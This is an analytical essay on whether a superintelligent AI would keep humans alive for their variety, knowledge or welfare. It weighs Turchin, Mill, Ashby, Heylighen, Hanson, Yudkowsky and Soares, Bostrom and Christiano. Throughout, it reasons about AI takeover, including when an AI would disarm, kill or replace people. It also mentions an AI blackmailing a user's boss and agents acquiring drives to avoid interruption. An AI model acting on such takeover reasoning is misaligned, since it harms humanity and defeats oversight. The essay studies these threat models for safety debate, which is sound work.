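A commenter on Turchin's 2017 version objected that Turchin wants to survive and would argue for his survival whether or not the arguments were sound, so an AI should treat them as weak evidence. Turchin answered that an AI should analyse arguments before discounting them, and that someone with a strong interest in a conclusion may find better arguments for it. The objection matters little here, because an AI can check the reasoning about option value and use its own estimates. For the same reason, a letter is unlikely to make much difference to a very capable AI. Turchin addresses his to a "young" AI, which is already cleverer than people but might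 still overlook something. He puts the chance that such a message would make an unsafe AI safer at around 1%.

### Whether an AI could be unsure of its own goal

An AI that knew everything about people might still be wrong about its own goal. In the 2023 letter, Turchin suggests that training could have given the AI a goal it does not fully understand. It might also have deliberately hidden part of its goal from itself so that an enemy could not discover that part and use it for blackmail. Turchin tells the AI that its creators know the correct version of its goal, so if it kills them, it will never find out what that is. He says it should keep them alive forever and not try to change their minds, because that might damage what they know.

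If this argument worked, it would protect people better than the others do, because it would give the AI a reason to leave their minds alone. But Turchin confuses what the makers meant the AI to want with what it does want. If the knowledge-maximiser found out that its engineers had meant it to promote human happiness, it would know more about them but would still want knowledge. Their intentions would affect its choices only if its goal referred to those intentions, for example if it wanted to do whatever they had in mind. An AI with that goal would have an excellent reason to keep its engineers, but they would already have solved much of the problem that the letters are meant to address.

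An AI could also be unsure what its own goal is, regardless of what anyone intended it to be. It would find most of the evidence in its code, its training records and its past behaviour. The people who trained it might be able to help, but most of the other eight billion people would not.

This kind of uncertainty gives the AI a reason to wait, even if it has no idea in which direction it might be mistaken. Suppose there is a 1% chance that its true goal makes living people worth 1,000 units, and an equal chance that it makes them worth minus 1,000. These possibilities cancel out if the AI decides now, but if it waits until it knows, it can keep people in the first case and remove them in the second. If their presence does no harm in the meantime, waiting is worth 10 units on average, before subtracting their upkeep.

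Turchin says that the AI should put off every irreversible act until it has either finished improving itself or built a complete model of the universe. A complete model might take forever, but the AI might finish improving itself quite soon. In the counter-letter, the critic adds that an AI that waited to be certain about itself would never be free to act, so it would do better to accept some risk.

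The AI could stop keeping people while it still had some doubt. Suppose it starts with a 1% chance that people matter to its goal in some way it has not yet noticed, then checks 90% of the ways this could be true and finds nothing. The remaining chance is about 0.1%, so keeping people is now worth about 1 unit. If the remaining possibilities are the hardest to check, and keeping people until it has checked them would still use 2 units, the AI will stop checking and stop keeping people.

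An AI that kept redesigning itself might raise new doubts about its goal as fast as it settled old ones, and people would be safer while that continued. But Bostrom expects agents with almost any goal to try to preserve it. An AI can hardly protect its goal through a redesign without knowing what it is, so it would have a strong reason to settle its doubts early.

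## The view that intelligence needs many values

An AI that had settled on a goal could still be wrong about how to achieve it. An old argument in political philosophy holds that anyone in that position should leave other people free to disagree and live differently, because they will expose mistakes that nobody else would notice. Its best-known version is John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). As a utilitarian, Mill judged rules and actions by how much happiness they produced overall. He argued that a society would be happier overall if it allowed a variety of opinions, values and ways of life.

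Mill starts from the premise that people are fallible. Someone who silences an opinion because he thinks it is false assumes that he can't be mistaken about it. Mill also thought that rival doctrines usually each contain part of the truth, so even a dissenter who is mostly wrong may supply the missing part. People discover errors when they attack one another's views. Mill argued that people could trust Newton's physics only because everyone had been free to challenge it and nobody had succeeded, though Einstein did about half a century later.

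In *On Liberty, Part 2*, Mill argues that people need to hear objections from those who believe them, because a teacher who rejects them won't put them as forcefully as possible. Without opponents, he thought, people praise even a true doctrine without discussing it, and it stops affecting how they live. He thought most Christians of his day sincerely professed that the poor are blessed but lived exactly like their neighbours.

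The book's third chapter, *Of Individuality as One of the Elements of Well Being*, extends the argument from opinions to conduct. A way of life that helps one person flourish may hold another back, and people find out what suits them by trying it. Mill therefore wanted society to permit "different experiments of living" as long as they did not injure others. He believed Europe had kept improving because its nations and classes were so different, and he feared it would stagnate as they became more alike.

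### A utilitarian who disagreed

James Fitzjames Stephen, a lawyer and later a judge, liked John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* when it came out. According to First of the Month, he came to distrust it over the next thirteen years, the last three spent in India, and he attacked it in *Liberty, Equality, Fraternity* (1873). The Spectator reviewed the book that June and classed him as a utilitarian of Jeremy Bentham's school rather than Mill's. Stephen and Mill broadly agreed that happiness was the test, but they disagreed about how much freedom and variety would produce the most of it.

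Stephen accused Mill of confusing the claim that there are many kinds of goodness with the claim that variety is good. He compared a nation in which everyone is sober with one in which half the people are habitual drunkards. The second is more varied, but Stephen thought the first would be happier and make more progress. He also doubted that free discussion leads people towards the truth.

Stephen thought liberty was useful in some circumstances and harmful in others. *Stephen's Critique of Mill's Idea of Liberty* (1993), Stuart Warner's foreword for Liberty Fund, explains that he compared it to a hole in a water pipe, because nobody can say how big the hole should be without knowing what the water is for. According to The Worthy House's blog review, *Liberty, Equality, Fraternity (James Fitzjames Stephen)*, he approved of compulsion when it aimed at something good, was likely to achieve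 it and its drawbacks were not too great. Henry Sidgwick's *Review of Fitzjames Stephen, Liberty, Equality, Fraternity* was mostly critical of the book but agreed that Mill had looked for absolute rules where the utilitarian method could not supply them.

An optimiser would side with Stephen on this point. It might find that dissent usually helps and leave people free most of the time, but it would restrict them whenever it expected that to raise its score. Mill's argument can give it a reason to tolerate particular dissenters, but not to promise tolerance in general.

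In *Of Individuality as One of the Elements of Well Being*, Mill also says that diversity is a good only "until mankind are much more capable" of seeing all sides of the truth. He expected people to settle more questions as they improved, and he welcomed this, although he wanted teachers to find a substitute for the mental exercise that real opponents had provided. A very capable AI might already have reached the stage at which Mill thought variety of opinion would matter less.

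Suppose a government is wrong about one question in five, dissenters expose half of its errors, and each correction is worth 100 units. Dissent is then worth 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 = 10 units per question. Now suppose an AI is wrong about one question in a thousand, and people can expose only one in a hundred of its errors because the rest are too hard for them to spot. Dissent is then worth 0.001 × 0.01 × 100 = 0.001 units per question, a ten-thousandth as much. It would be worth 10 units only if each correction were worth a million units.

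A correction might well be worth that much to an AI that controlled a planet. Mill's argument therefore still has some force for rare, enormous mistakes that the AI can't detect by itself. Copies of the AI would share its blind spots, but people might notice them because they learned about the world differently.

The AI could also build varied minds of its own, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out. To meet Mill's demand for sincere opponents, those minds would need different beliefs, but they could share a final goal. Two astronomers can disagree about the age of a star while both want only to know the answer. The AI would also have less need of opponents to remind it why it holds its beliefs, because it could store the reasons for each belief and reread them. Mill cares that different lives suit different people because he wants people to be happy. A knowledge-maximiser might want to know which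 lives suit whom, but it would have no reason to let anyone live the life that suited them.

### The law of requisite variety

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby helped to found cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. His law of requisite variety, set out in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), is a mathematical result about how much variety a regulator needs. A regulator is anything that acts to keep an outcome steady despite disturbances.

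For example, a regulator might have to keep a greenhouse at 20°C. The weather is the disturbance, and the regulator can heat the greenhouse, cool it or do nothing. The table gives the temperature for each combination of weather and action.

| Weather | Heat | Do nothing | Cool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frost | 20°C | 10°C | 0°C |
| Mild | 30°C | 20°C | 10°C |
| Heatwave | 40°C | 30°C | 20°C |

A regulator with all three responses can keep the greenhouse at 20°C in any weather. Without the cooler, it can't get the temperature below 30°C in a heatwave. If its only option is to do nothing, every change in the weather reaches the plants.

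Each column contains three different temperatures, so no response gives the same result in two kinds of weather. In any table like this, the number of different outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. With twelve disturbances and four responses, there are at least three outcomes, whichever responses the regulator chooses. To hold the outcome at a single value, the regulator needs as many responses as there are disturbances it must treat differently. If opening a window gave 20°C in both mild and hot weather, two responses would be enough for all three kinds of weather.

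The law concerns the number of available responses, and one thermostat with three settings has as many as the greenhouse requires. The law therefore doesn't show that an AI in a complicated world would need a diverse society around it. It also doesn't require a variety of values, because it takes the goal of 20°C as given. Three thermostats set to 15, 20 and 25°C would work against one another and waste fuel. The theorems about group problem-solving likewise concern different methods for reaching a shared goal. An AI that needed more responses could add them to its own software, as some AI systems already do by keeping archives of varied programs.

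The law may even give an AI a reason to reduce human variety. Eight billion people with their own plans are a large source of disturbances for an AI trying to keep something steady. The AI could add columns to its table by developing a response to everything people might do. It could also remove rows by making people more alike or by having fewer of them.

### Many values inside one mind

Heylighen argues that intelligence needs many values. He draws on a 1972 paper in which Ashby argued that reaching a goal in the real world means keeping many interacting variables within acceptable limits. An animal, for example, has to stay fed, watered, warm and uninjured all at once.

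In Heylighen's account, evolution solved this problem by giving animals many internal tests, which he calls "vicarious selectors", psychologist Donald Campbell's term. They are vicarious because they stop harmful behavior before natural selection kills the animal. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry. Selectors that evolved later help animals avoid dangers further ahead. Pain makes an animal pull back from a thorn, while foresight keeps it out of the thorn bush. Nothing in the animal combines all these signals into one score.

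The selectors often conflict. A hungry person eats freely, then remembers wanting to lose weight once their stomach is fuller. An animal approaching food may run away when it hears a twig crack. Heylighen regards this inconsistency as an advantage. When one value favours an extreme action, others counteract it, and a value that was outweighed earlier can take over when conditions change. He concludes that a superintelligence would not remove this pluralism about values, because it keeps intelligence adaptive in a world that nobody can fully predict. He sees a rudimentary form of it in language models, which tend to list several approaches rather than one optimal solution when asked how to tackle climate change.

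Heylighen also argues that nobody could compute a single utility function for the open world. A chess player has about 30 possible moves per turn, and a game lasts about 60 turns, so there are 30⁶⁰, or roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms. Outside games and texts, the number of things that could happen next has no limit. An intelligent agent must therefore start with a sense of what is relevant, and he thinks only a broad set of values can provide one.

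On these grounds, Heylighen rejects the scenario in which instrumental convergence leads an AI to remove people as obstacles. An AI that wanted to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to consider hurricanes, termites, software bugs, nesting birds and endless other obstacles. It would also have to consider how its remedies interact. Replacing wood with metal keeps out termites but introduces rust, and replacing metal with concrete introduces concrete rot. Heylighen thinks no amount of computing power would be enough to finish the list. He adds that forcing a single goal on a language model would make it less creative, and therefore worse at achieving even that goal.

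The calculation shows that an agent can't find the best possible plan, but an agent can pursue one goal very effectively without it. Chess programs beat every human player although none of them examines 10⁸⁸ sequences. They estimate how good a position is and look closely at the promising moves. Heylighen answers that such shortcuts work only in their own field, and that an agent in the open world needs something much broader. That may be right, but all the shortcuts could still serve one final goal. In his own account, natural selection produced the whole range of animal values by a single test, how well they helped animals survive and reproduce.

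The AI would not need to remove every obstacle to its goal. Farmers have cleared forests without first listing everything that might go wrong with a farm. An AI that dealt with the most serious obstacles as they arose might treat people as an obstacle long before it dealt with minor ones, such as nesting birds.

Even if Heylighen is right that intelligence needs many values, one mind can hold them all, just as one animal can feel both hunger and fear. An AI could have a hundred competing values with no people around it. Those values would restrain it from harming people only if at least one of them concerned people. Heylighen can reply that language models have absorbed such concerns from human texts, and he puts the chance that one would suggest feeding people into a paperclip factory at zero. But in that case people are safe because some of the AI's values concern them, regardless of how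 many values it has.

Heylighen bases his conclusion that people have little to fear on pluralism and also on the argument that language models have no drives of their own. He says users give the models goals, and developers and customers select them for being useful. If the power failed, a model would stop and do nothing to restore it. Living things, by contrast, evolved to compete for resources. People have all the conflicting values he describes and still fight wars and seize thrones, which he attributes to natural selection. So by his own account, an agent can have many values and still be dangerous.

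It is harder to assume that AI agents lack drives when developers train them to pursue goals. Heylighen compares reinforcement learning, in which a system repeats whatever earned it a reward, to natural selection. He mainly considers rewards for satisfying users, which he expects to make a system submissive and too eager to please. If developers instead rewarded an agent for completing long tasks by whatever means worked, training would strengthen any habit that helped, which could include getting more computing power or avoiding interruption. The agent's task would still come from somebody else, but the agent might pursue it as stubbornly as an animal looks for food.

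He accepts part of this. An AI might try to save its user's job by digging up material to blackmail the user's boss, and he hopes developers can train such behaviour away. He is more worried about agents that can copy themselves. If the copies varied, the ones best at spreading would become the most common and might compete with people for electricity. His case against the convergence scenario is therefore more convincing for a chatbot that answers questions than for an agent that has learned to get results over months. His argument about agents is theoretical, and experiments would have to settle how often training on results produces lasting drives.

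Heylighen gives one reason why an AI would want many people and not just many values. Human knowledge came from billions of people acting in the world over thousands of years, and he doubts that an AI could extend it far by thinking harder about what it already knows. He expects people and AI to form a "Global Brain", in which each makes up for the other's limits. This argument depends on machines remaining poor at gathering knowledge for themselves, which is a separate claim from the one about values.

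### Variety among cultures

The economist Robin Hanson has argued since 2024, in *Beware Cultural Drift* and many other essays, that humanity has too little variety between cultures. He is concerned about the future of civilisation rather than what an AI would do with people, but his reasoning would apply to any ruler who wanted a civilisation to keep adapting.

For most of history, people lived in many small cultures with different norms. Famine, disease and war destroyed cultures whose norms worked badly, and others copied the cultures that did well. Nobody had to understand why a norm worked. In the last few centuries, trade, travel and mass media have merged these cultures into a few large ones, and educated people around the world now share many of the same values. Wealth and peace also allow a culture with harmful norms to last much longer. Hanson argues that norms now change quickly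 for reasons that have little to do with whether they work, so cultures drift toward norms that work badly. His main evidence is the fall in birth rates, which are now too low in most rich countries to maintain the population.

Hanson accepts that companies and technologies still compete within a single culture and improve as a result. He worries about the norms and values that members of a culture must share, because selection can improve those only by acting on whole cultures, which it can't do if there is only one.

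In 1930, the biologist Ronald Fisher described an exact link between variety and adaptation in his fundamental theorem of natural selection. According to the theorem, selection raises a population's average fitness at a rate equal to the genetic variance in fitness. Fitness here is roughly success in leaving descendants, and variance measures how widely individuals differ.

A simplified version also works for cultures. Suppose two cultures of equal size pass on their norms unchanged. In each generation the first shrinks by 10% and the second grows by 10%, so their growth factors are 0.9 and 1.1, which average 1. After one generation, the second culture has 55% of the people, and the average factor is 0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 1.1 = 1.01. The rise of 0.01 equals the variance, 0.1². The average would rise by 0.09 if the cultures shrank and grew by 30% instead, and would not rise if they were identical.

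The theorem covers only the effect of selection. The environment may get worse faster than selection can improve the population, and new variants may be harmful. Selection also uses up the variety it depends on. After 20 generations in the first example, the shrinking culture has less than 2% of the people, and improvement has almost stopped. Improvement can continue only if somebody keeps supplying new cultures.

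An AI might accept this argument and still treat people badly. Selection improves a population because the less successful variants become rarer or disappear, so an AI that kept human cultures for this purpose would need some of them to fail. It might also have to keep them apart, because cultures that can freely copy one another tend to merge.

Fitness also differs from the AI's goal. Hanson thinks that small, fast-growing religious groups such as the Amish may one day replace today's dominant culture. That would be success by Fisher's standard, but a knowledge-maximiser would be unlikely to want it, since most Amish children leave school at about 14. The AI could use its own measure to decide which cultures continued. If it understood cultures well enough to predict which norms would work, it would not need the trials. Hanson's argument depends on people not understanding their own cultures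 that well.

An AI that ran millions of copies of itself would create a monoculture, and Hanson's argument gives it some reason to make the copies differ. Varying their methods would be fairly safe, but varying their final values would be riskier because, as in Heylighen's warning, the copies that were best at spreading would become the most common, even if they did nothing for the original goal. An AI that wanted to keep its goal would therefore try to get varied methods without varied values. People bring both, and the AI cannot easily get their methods without their values while they remain free.

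## The view that an optimiser would not need humans

Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI could do without people's methods as well as their values. In the online supplement to their 2025 book, they respond to a long list of hopes about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at every kind of thinking. Their two central answers, according to *Resources for Chapter 5*, are that people are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem and that an AI is unlikely to care about people even a little.

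*Will AI find us useful to keep around?* grants, for the sake of argument, that even a superintelligence would benefit from varied perspectives. An optimiser would then look for the best source of them. Human minds all come from one line of evolution, have similar brains and each learn from a single lifetime in a human body. Someone designing minds for variety could change all three.

The designed minds might also use less energy. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts. If an AI could build minds that each contributed as much as a person but ran on 10 watts, the same 800 gigawatts would run 80 billion of them, and the AI could make each one different. The 10-watt figure is a guess about future technology, but any figure below 100 would favour the designed minds.

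An AI could still have both people and minds of its own design. Once it had billions of designed minds, one more might add less than a person would, and the AI would then do better to keep the person. This is Musk's point about scope. So Yudkowsky and Soares need a stronger claim than that designed minds are better on average. They need to claim that the AI could get whatever people still add in some other way, with fewer resources. They can reply that the AI would design minds to fill that gap. If people kept noticing mistakes that its other minds missed, it could find out why and build a mind that noticed them too.

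### Being good at something and being the best way to get it

*Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, another page of the supplement, tests the hopeful reasoning on a goal that nobody finds inspiring: symmetry. An optimist could argue that an AI that wanted symmetry would surely keep people, because their left and right sides match and they manufacture car wheels, which are very symmetrical.

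An optimiser, however, compares people with everything else it could make from the same material. People are fairly symmetrical, but the AI could rearrange the atoms of a human body into something more symmetrical, and turn human cities into factories that make symmetrical objects faster than people do.

Now suppose the AI's idea of symmetry is so peculiar that it ranks human bodies very highly. The people alive today would still not be the most symmetrical humans possible, so the AI could clone the most symmetrical person or engineer more symmetrical ones. It would have no reason to let the clones run around, because it could fit more of them into the same space by storing them, as factory farms do with hens. Even this would end once the AI found a way to get the same symmetry without living bodies. The people alive today would stay alive, free and well only if the AI's taste favoured them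 at every step.

The example doesn't fit variety perfectly because, unlike symmetry, variety requires a collection. An AI that wanted variety would gain nothing by cloning its favourite human, but it could still make the collection more varied. Suppose a thousand people use fifty methods between them. The AI could keep one person for each method and use the resources it saved to build 950 minds with methods nobody had tried. Nobody selected the present population for variety, so it is unlikely to be the most varied one that the Earth's resources could support.

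In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same reasoning to Musk's plan. They conclude that an AI that cared about truth above all else would be lethal, because happy, healthy, free people are not an efficient way to produce truths. But the AI would endanger a less efficient source of truth only if it wanted the resources that source uses or feared what that source might do. Much therefore depends on how many resources humans would use and how much of a threat they would pose.

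### Starting from the wanted outcome

Yudkowsky and Soares also think that so many people find the hopeful arguments convincing because they start with a pleasant outcome, such as a world where AIs keep humans around, and then invent reasons why an AI might want it. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend asking first what the AI wants and how it could get more of it efficiently, and then whether that would involve people.

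This warning is fair, because somebody who searches a hundred possible goals for one that would spare humanity will probably find one but learn little about the other ninety-nine. Turchin's suggestion that people could serve as components of a computer seems to come from such a search, since an AI that needed a computer would be unlikely to consider people first.

Still, how somebody arrived at an argument does not show that it is wrong, and a pessimist can search for bad outcomes just as selectively. Yudkowsky and Soares add that there are far more scenarios in which an AI does something else than scenarios in which it builds a flourishing human civilisation. That is true, but it does not settle how likely each scenario is. A pack of cards has far more disordered arrangements than ordered ones, yet new packs come in order because the manufacturer sorts them. If variety really made people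 indispensable, it would similarly make the scenarios in which they survive more likely. So the argument from variety still needs an answer on its merits, and the symmetry example is a better answer than the count of scenarios.

### Agents with other goals

An optimiser may have another reason to do without people: they have their own goals. If people control a tenth of the planet's energy and use it for their own projects, an AI whose goal is knowledge gets little from that tenth, even if they never oppose it. They might also resist when it tries to take more, or build a rival AI that shares their goals. Varied minds that shared the AI's goal would cause none of these problems.

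Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a *singleton* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy, and it controls the main features of its territory, such as who gets which land. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine could each be a singleton. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form one. An agency with a large enough lead in AI could use that lead to stop everyone else from catching up, and with good enough surveillance it might stay in power for ever.

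A singleton avoids some kinds of waste that independent agents find hard to prevent. Bostrom's examples include arms races, which consume resources even if nobody fights, and a race to colonise space in which the competitors use up much of what they are competing for. An optimiser that expected to lose resources in these ways would have a reason to stop anyone else from acting independently on a large scale.

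But a singleton need not be uniform. Bostrom says that it could contain an enormous variety of agents pursuing different goals, as a liberal democracy does, and that a superintelligent one might deliberately increase its internal diversity if this served its goals. He also points out that a singleton makes all of civilisation depend on a single system. When one country stagnates, others can overtake it or offer a better example, but a singleton has no neighbours to learn from. A good one might therefore maintain a range of societies. An optimiser could see the same advantage, but it could get much of it from societies it designed itself, and it would allow no society to become a threat.

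Complete control would also make people less dangerous. In a comment on Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano says he thinks killing most humans might be the easiest way for a fairly weak AI to win a conflict. He calls this consideration a rounding error for a very powerful AI. He estimates that even a moderately advanced civilisation could keep the chance of humanity seriously inconveniencing it below one in a billion, using much less than a trillionth of its resources. If he is right, the danger from people would give a powerful AI a good reason to disarm and watch them, but only a weak reason to kill them.

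People could also die without any conflict. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* concludes that if an AI had full control and no motive at all to keep humans alive, its industrial expansion would drive them extinct. Their usefulness could give the AI such a motive, if it were worth more to the AI than the resources needed to keep them alive.

### What it would cost to spare the Earth

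The cost could be tiny. Suppose an AI surrounds the Sun with solar collectors, a structure known as a Dyson sphere, and leaves a gap so that sunlight still reaches the Earth. The Sun's light spreads over a sphere with a radius equal to the Earth's distance from the Sun, d, and the Earth blocks a disc with its own radius, r. The share of the light that the AI gives up is the area of the disc divided by the area of the sphere:

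πr² / 4πd² = (6.4 × 10⁶ m)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹ m)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

That is about 4.5 parts in 10 billion. Leaving people alone might also delay the AI's expansion, since the AI could not strip the Earth for materials. Redwood Research estimates that the delay would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year, and that the AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually obtain as a result.

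Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, answered in 2024 that an AI would need a reason to make even a small sacrifice. He used the example of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, who had about $170 billion. About $77 is the same fraction of that fortune as Earth's share of the Sun's light, and Arnault will not send a stranger $77 just because he can afford it. He might well spend $77 on something he wanted, but his wanting it would explain the purchase far better than his wealth would. Even if he gave money away at random, the stranger would be unlikely to get any, because his fortune would cover only about two billion gifts of $77 and there are far more than two billion things he could spend it on. Similarly, an AI that left a gap in its Dyson sphere to let sunlight reach Earth would have slightly less energy for everything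 else it wants, so it would need some reason to leave one.

It also seems unlikely that every AI would be content with a few gigawatts. Yudkowsky imagines one that escapes into the woods with a small solar panel and bothers nobody. He says the company that made it would call it a failure and build another.

Yudkowsky is answering people who rely only on the size of the solar system. Someone who thinks people are useful to the AI can reply that it would give up very little energy by leaving the Earth its sunlight, so people would not have to contribute much in return. If the AI's knowledge grew in proportion to its energy, people would only have to add more than 4.5 parts in 10 billion to the total. They could add even less if each extra unit of energy added less knowledge than the last. For example, if doubling the AI's energy raised its knowledge by only 10%, giving up the Earth's sunlight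 would reduce the total by about 0.6 parts in 10 billion. It is not obvious that eight billion people would add less than that, so their inefficiency alone does not show that the AI would learn more without them.

But the low bar also applies to arrangements that use fewer resources. People's bodies use 800 gigawatts, about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Growing their food would take much more, but still a small fraction of the total. An AI that wanted what people contribute could house them in space and use the rest of the Earth's sunlight itself. It would leave them on an untouched Earth only if it expected their life there to produce enough extra knowledge to make up for the sunlight it gave up.

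### Trade with a more capable partner

Some people hope that humans could trade with the AI for the sunlight. They appeal to the law of comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo made famous in the nineteenth century. Under this law, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky illustrates it with two imaginary countries that make hot dogs and buns. The table gives the hours of work each country needs to make them.

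| | 10 hot dogs | 15 buns |
|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 hours | 4 hours |
| Sylvania | 10 hours | 10 hours |

Suppose each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania works 50. If Freedonia trades 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, which takes 25 hours. Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs and no buns, which takes 45 hours. Both save time, even though Freedonia is faster at making both foods.

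Freedonia could make 2.25 buns in the time it spends on one hot dog, while Sylvania could make only 1.5 in the time it spends on one. Both therefore gain from trading at any price between 1.5 and 2.25 buns per hot dog, and here they trade at 2. An AI that was better than people at everything might likewise gain by buying some of their work.

The pay for that work could be too low to live on. A person who runs on 100 watts uses 2.4 kilowatt-hours a day. If the AI could do that person's daily work with 0.1 kilowatt-hours, it would pay them at most that much, and they would need at least 24 times the energy they earned. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work was often worth less than their hay, and Yudkowsky notes that owners could send them to the glue factory.

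Economists and others who expect human work to keep its value have a reasonable case for the near future. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* argues that computing power used for one task is not available for another, so people will keep the tasks that would take too much of it. But it notes that comparative advantage does not determine how the two sides share the gains. The forum post *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* argues that people are too different from AIs to share the fate of horses, partly because people who own AIs will spend some of their gains on human services. Its author agrees in the comments that guaranteed work need not pay enough to buy food. People who owned AIs would have an income even if their own work were worth nothing, but only while the AIs respected their property.

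The law also assumes that each side can refuse to trade and keep what it has. A contributor to the discussion of *Comparative Advantage and AI* points out that the law compares trading with leaving each other alone, and that one side might do better still by killing the other and taking its possessions. In the example, trade saves Freedonia one hour of work. If seizing Sylvania's fields would save it five, Freedonia would do better to seize them. Europeans traded extensively with Native Americans and still took their land.

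Even people whose work was very valuable might not be free. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* examines the conditions under which trade benefits both sides and casts doubt on whether those conditions would hold between people and a superintelligence. A commenter on it adds that if people could produce more with their sunlight than the AI could, the AI could probably force them to do so.

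People would do well from trade only if they could offer something the AI could not get elsewhere with fewer resources. Records of human history are one candidate, but the AI could sell those without keeping anyone alive. The most plausible survival story that Yudkowsky and Soares know of is that an AI keeps records of the humans it killed and one day meets distant aliens who want to buy a copy. The aliens might then run digital versions of those people for their own purposes.

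### What an AI with random goals would do

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow questions whether powerful AIs would be likely to seek resources or remove rivals. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose goals nobody knows, and models those goals by giving every possible world a random value. No world is expected to score higher than any other, and we can't infer one world's value from another's. He then proves that for any two actions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one. If her only options were to spare people or kill them, each would have a 50% chance.

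When Sia has more options or makes a series of choices, some actions become more likely than others. Gallow finds that she tends to favour actions that leave less to chance, preserve her present desires, and give her more choices later. To see why she would favour having more choices later, suppose somebody offers her ten different prizes, one a day, and the game ends when she takes one. She takes the first prize only if she likes it more than all nine others, so there is a 90% chance that she waits.

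Gallow finds no general tendency to stay alive, gather resources, develop technology or become more intelligent. He also stresses that a tendency is not a guarantee. People who pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are unlikely to pick either. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Southan, Ward and Semler, disputes even the tendency he considers best supported, arguing that an agent can be instrumentally rational without preserving its goals.

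None of Gallow's three tendencies clearly favours killing people. Trying to kill them could leave more to chance, because they might fight back in unpredictable ways. People might also give Sia more decisions to make, because agents tend to force decisions on one another. The tendency to keep choices open somewhat supports Turchin's argument for waiting.

Gallow's results do not show that Sia would keep people, though. Keeping a large, free and healthy humanity is only one of the many things she could do. He proves that if she has three options, she has at least a 25% chance of choosing each one, but this guaranteed minimum halves with every option added. With twenty options, it is about one in 500,000. The true chance could be much higher, but his proof gives no reason to expect that.

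His way of drawing goals is also unrealistic because it treats the values of similar worlds as unrelated. An agent that likes a world with a thousand paperclips would probably also like one with 1,001. If similar worlds tend to have similar values, agents may have more reason than he finds to choose means that help produce many similar outcomes. The argument that a knowledge-maximiser would keep people also starts from a specified goal. Energy would help such an agent learn, so whether it kept people would depend on how much it could learn by using that energy in other ways.

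### A slight concern for people

Christiano replies instead that an AI might care a little about people for their own sake, and that a little could be enough. Humans care somewhat about what weaker creatures want, even creatures that can do nothing for them. He thinks humanity would devote more than a millionth of its resources to such creatures if it had to, while the AIs he is discussing might devote only a trillionth.

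The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and a trillionth of that is nearly 500 times the 800 gigawatts that people's bodies need. Leaving the whole Earth in sunlight would take about 450 trillionths of the Sun's output, but for an AI that controlled thousands of similar stars, that would be less than a trillionth of the total.

Christiano gives several reasons why an AI might have some concern of this kind. Developers train AIs to imitate people, many of whom are kind, and reward the AIs for treating people well. An AI with a large, messy set of preferences would also have many chances to acquire one that favoured people. He still puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%.

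Soares replied that there are many ways to care about what weaker creatures want, and that most of them would not leave people alive and well. An AI might grant people's wishes so literally that only the most careful survived. It might also prefer to use the same resources to replace people with something it considered an improvement. Similarly, Soares says he might spend $5 to give all the fish in the world what they want, but not if the same $5 could turn them into creatures that understood friendship. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* adds that an AI could behave nicely 95% of the time for many different reasons, so this behaviour doesn't show that it is 95% nice.

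Neither side has much evidence. Humans are our only example of highly capable minds, and they show some concern for weaker creatures, which makes it hard to believe that such concern is almost impossible in an AI. But Soares is right that people would need a particular kind of concern from an AI, and few humans give cows what the cows would choose.

Whoever is right, the argument is no longer about whether people are useful. Wanting people to have what they want is a final value, and an AI with that value would spare them even if they never discovered anything and were all identical. Soares gives the example of horses in *But why would the AI kill us?* They stopped being economically useful, and the ones that remain are there because some people enjoy having them around. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an AI that cared about people's welfare could treat them well, but they doubt that anyone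 knows how to build one.

Usefulness could still lead an AI that cared a little about people to leave them on the Earth. Suppose leaving them there would lose the AI 4.5 units of value, while their discoveries were worth 3 units to it and their welfare 2. Neither would be enough alone, but together they come to 5, so the AI would leave people where they were. If it did not care about them at all, the discoveries would have to be worth more than 4.5 units, and the AI would still prefer to get them in a way that lost it less, if it could find one.

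## Which aggregate measures reward variety

How much people's discoveries are worth to an optimiser depends partly on how its measure adds things up. Suppose an AI has one unit of energy to divide among three kinds of researcher: people and two designs of its own, Alpha and Beta. With the whole unit, Alpha would produce 10 units of knowledge, Beta 9 and people 1. Let a, b and h be the shares that go to Alpha, Beta and humans. If the measure is a plain sum, the total is

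10a + 9b + h

Moving 1% of the energy from Beta to Alpha adds 0.01 units, and moving 1% from people to Alpha adds 0.09. So the AI gives Alpha all the energy, for a total of 10 units. This is a *corner solution*, an optimum that puts everything into one option. Beta gets nothing even though it is 90% as good as Alpha, so an AI with this measure has no reason to keep variety.

### Diminishing returns

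The answer changes if each kind has diminishing returns, meaning that each extra bit of energy adds less knowledge than the one before. A team of botanists, for example, finds the common plants first and then takes longer over each new one. Suppose a kind needs four times the energy to produce twice the knowledge. The measure is then

10√a + 9√b + √h

At the best division, a little more energy must add the same amount wherever it goes, because otherwise the AI could gain by moving some. The amounts it adds are the slopes of the three terms, so

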